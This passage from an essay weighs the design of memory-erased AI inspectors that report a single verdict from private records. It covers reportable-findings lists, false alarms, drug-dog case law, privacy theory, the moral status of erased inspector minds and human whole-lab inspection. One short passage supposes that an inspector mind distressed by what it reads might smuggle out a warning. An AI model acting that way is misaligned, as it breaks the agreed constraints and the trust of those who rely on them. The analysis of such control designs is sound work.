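The outside party also has an incentive to misuse the procedure. If a failing verdict lets outsiders see more, those curious about the community have a reason to push for a rule that the community will break. The parties can reduce this incentive by having a panel that neither side controls carry out the later steps.

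### Seeing a wrong and saying nothing

An inspector checking whether anyone has punished a resident for pausing might find a plan to poison a city's water. If it is allowed to report only on such punishment, it has to report a pass and forget the plan.

Most people would condemn a human inspector who did this. Even professions that depend on secrecy make exceptions. In the 1976 Tarasoff case, for example, the Supreme Court of California held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone may have to take steps to protect that person. But if the inspector could report anything it considered grave, the community would have agreed to a general police search.

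A compromise is to agree on a short list of extra findings that the inspector may report. Suppose the list contains plans to kill many people, the torture of a resident, and the theft of minds from elsewhere. With a pass or fail on the main question and a yes or no on each extra item, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible reports, so the maximum information in a report rises from one bit to four. If the inspector could report only the most serious extra finding, there would be eight possible reports and a maximum of three bits. The average increase is much smaller. If each item were true of one community in 1,000, and the inspector made no mistakes, the three yes-or-no answers together would add only about 0.03 bits.

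False alarms are probably a bigger problem. Suppose the inspector detected 95% of real plans to kill many people and raised a false alarm in 1% of innocent communities. With one real plan per 1,000 communities, about 91% of the alarms would be false, and each might lead to an armed raid. The parties could send these alarms to a court instead of the outside party. The outside party would still receive only one bit, and a judge could ask for more evidence before any raid.

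They also have to decide whether the inspector should search for the listed wrongs or only report those it happens to find. Searching means reading more files and judging residents on matters unrelated to the welfare floor. If the inspector reports only what it comes across, it reads no extra files, but outsiders shouldn't take the lack of a report as evidence that nothing is wrong.

The list would also tend to grow, because few people would want to argue publicly for leaving a terrible crime off it. Abelson and colleagues note that the EU's interest in client-side scanning had already extended from child abuse to terrorism and organised crime. To limit this, the parties could require all of them to sign before an item is added, and have the whole list expire when the plan does.

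Even with a list, some grave wrongs would stay hidden. But if the community would otherwise admit nobody, its neighbours are no worse off, because those wrongs would have stayed hidden anyway. The objection is stronger when an amnesic inspector replaces a human who would have been free to speak.

### Whether a forgotten search still intrudes

American courts have considered a similar question about dogs. In United States v. Place (1983), agents at a New York airport had a trained dog sniff a passenger's luggage for drugs. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The sniff revealed only whether the luggage contained narcotics, and nobody had to open it. The passenger still won, because the Court found it unreasonable for the agents to have held the luggage for 90 minutes.

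Illinois v. Caballes (2005) extended this reasoning to cars. While one state trooper wrote a warning for speeding, another walked a dog around the car, and the dog detected marijuana in the boot. The Court held that a sniff that reveals only contraband doesn't infringe any legitimate privacy interest, because drivers have none in contraband. In dissent, Justice Ginsburg warned that the decision would allow police to sweep parked cars with dogs without suspecting anyone. Justice Souter objected that the infallible dog is a legal fiction, citing a study in which dogs gave false alerts in 12.5% to 60% of tests, depending on the length of the search.

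Florida v. Harris (2013) concerned the reliability of drug-detection dogs. Florida's highest court had required the police to produce records of how a dog performed in real searches. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this strict requirement and held that certification after controlled tests can be enough if the defendant can challenge it. It reasoned that field records don't show the drugs a dog failed to detect, and that an apparent false alarm may be a response to drugs that were there earlier. An amnesic inspector would also depend heavily on controlled tests, because it erases the evidence that could show whether its real verdicts were right.

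These cases offer only limited support for the inspector. A dog never learns what else is in the bag, but an AI inspector may read a resident's diary to find out whether it mentions a threat. The cases therefore better support a filter that removes everything except pause requests than an inspector that reads everything and forgets. A welfare inspector also works inside the residents' home, and in Florida v. Jardines (2013), the Court held that police had carried out a search by taking a dog onto a homeowner's porch, because they had entered private property to gather evidence.

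Philosophers disagree about whether people lose privacy when their information is read and then forgotten. On one view, people lose privacy only when someone gains knowledge about them. Macnish (2018) describes a man who leaves his diary in a café and returns to find it in front of a stranger. Macnish argues that if the stranger hasn't opened it, the man has temporarily lost control of the diary but hasn't lost any privacy. On the rival view, often traced to Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), people have privacy if they can decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. On this view, a resident loses privacy when her government admits an inspector without asking her, even if the inspector retains nothing.

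Under the knowledge view, an AI inspector that is an ordinary program and understands nothing resembles a spam filter, because nobody gains knowledge of the diary. If the inspector is a mind, somebody has read the diary, even if they remember it for only an hour. Residents therefore have more reason to feel that someone has watched them when there is more reason to worry about the inspector's own welfare.

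Neither view fully covers the *chilling effect*, in which people who think that someone may be watching avoid lawful things they would otherwise do. Abelson and colleagues warn that scanning phones could have this effect on free speech. Some evidence of it comes from other kinds of surveillance. Penney (2016) studied 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism and found that readership fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. A comparison over time can't fully exclude other causes, but it suggests that believing they are being watched may be enough to change what people read.

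Forgetting would prevent this only if the residents believed that the inspector would forget. Even then, they might avoid dark jokes in case the inspector misread one and failed the whole community. A narrow, published rule would help, because residents would know that only threats about pausing counted. Some chilling is desirable, since the inspection is meant to discourage supervisors from making those threats. Hanson describes a similar effect more favourably, expecting emulations that suspect they are in a test to be especially loyal and reliable.

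### If the inspector is a mind

Erasing an ordinary program harms nobody, but erasing an inspector might, if it is a mind with interests of its own. In Hanson's forecast, emulations routinely make short-lived copies called *spurs*, which do a task and then end or retire before the workday is over. Police spurs study private information and report only legal violations. Two spurs can also enter a "safe" that releases a single bit, much like the two acquaintances copied into a sealed box. Hanson predicts that emulations would see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death.

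This is a prediction about attitudes and doesn't show that ending a spur is harmless. Hanson assumes a highly competitive economy in which spurs do most of the work, so emulations that objected to ending would presumably find few jobs. Bostrom and Shulman's warning about engineered consent also applies, because people could select or train an inspector until it accepted its own erasure. Its acceptance would be better evidence if it had a real chance to refuse without penalty.

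The method of forgetting may matter as well. If a mind does the inspection and then returns to a state saved that morning, it loses a few hours of memory, as a patient might after a sedative. If the parties instead make a copy and delete it, whether this is only memory loss depends on whether the copy is a separate individual. The earlier plan used a thousand copies for about an hour and a half each. If each copy is a separate individual, the inspection has created and ended a thousand individuals, whose lives totalled about two months; otherwise, a single mind has forgotten an inspection a thousand times.

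Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* also suggests that developers of the most advanced AI systems keep enough information to reconstruct them later, preferably including the full state of each instance when it ends. People could then revive the systems and improve their existence if they turned out to matter morally. This conflicts with forgetting, because an inspector's final state contains everything it read. Saving that state would defeat the purpose of the inspection, but without it people could not make amends to the inspector.

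The community could keep the inspector's saved state itself, since it already has the secrets. But it would then hold a mind that may have just given it a failing verdict, so unlocking the state should require a second key from an independent body. The parties can safely save the model's frozen weights, but these don't record what happened to the model during the inspection.

An inspector that has a mind might also suffer while it works. It could spend hours reading about abuse, knowing that it can't help and will soon forget. This would give it a motive to smuggle out a warning, so its suffering would be a security problem as well as a moral one. Using a simple program avoids both problems when one can answer the question. Otherwise, a list of reportable findings would at least spare the inspector from keeping silent about the worst things it sees.

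### Sending people instead

Many of these objections would be weaker if the inspectors were people who could remember, answer questions and speak up. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for using such inspectors under a possible agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. It argues that the two countries don't need to wait for privacy-preserving tools that can withstand a hostile state, because each could place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, an approach it calls *whole-lab inspection*.

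Inspectors would work on site, question employees and examine hardware. They would have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, much of which the companies already collect. AI systems could help them search this material. The governments would look for undeclared projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computers each side had declared, then checking satellite images and electricity use.

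The essay concedes that this would open each country's companies to a rival, but argues that their secrets leak anyway because employees change jobs, researchers publish their work, and states can bribe insiders or break into networks. It also argues that both governments would have a strong reason to accept, since uncontrolled AI development anywhere could endanger both.

This is a good argument about research methods, which may be out of date within months. It is much weaker for secrets that stay valuable or that a thief needs to take only once. A resident whose file leaks may spend years as someone's captive, which is a worse harm than a company losing some of its lead because its methods leaked. The community also has less to gain from a mutual agreement, because outsiders aren't offering to let it inspect them.

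The essay's historical precedent is the American and Russian inspectors who entered each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. The treaties let the host cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two countries accepted human inspectors partly because they had limited what the inspectors could learn.

Whole-lab inspection still has practical advantages over an amnesic inspector. It needs no new technology, and a person walking through a building may notice a locked room that isn't in any log. The essay presents it as a starting point that would give governments time to develop more sophisticated methods. The community could divide the work, letting people trace the power cables and count the computers while an amnesic inspector read the diaries. The visitors would remember the building's layout, which could help a thief, but they would not have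 read anything a resident had written.
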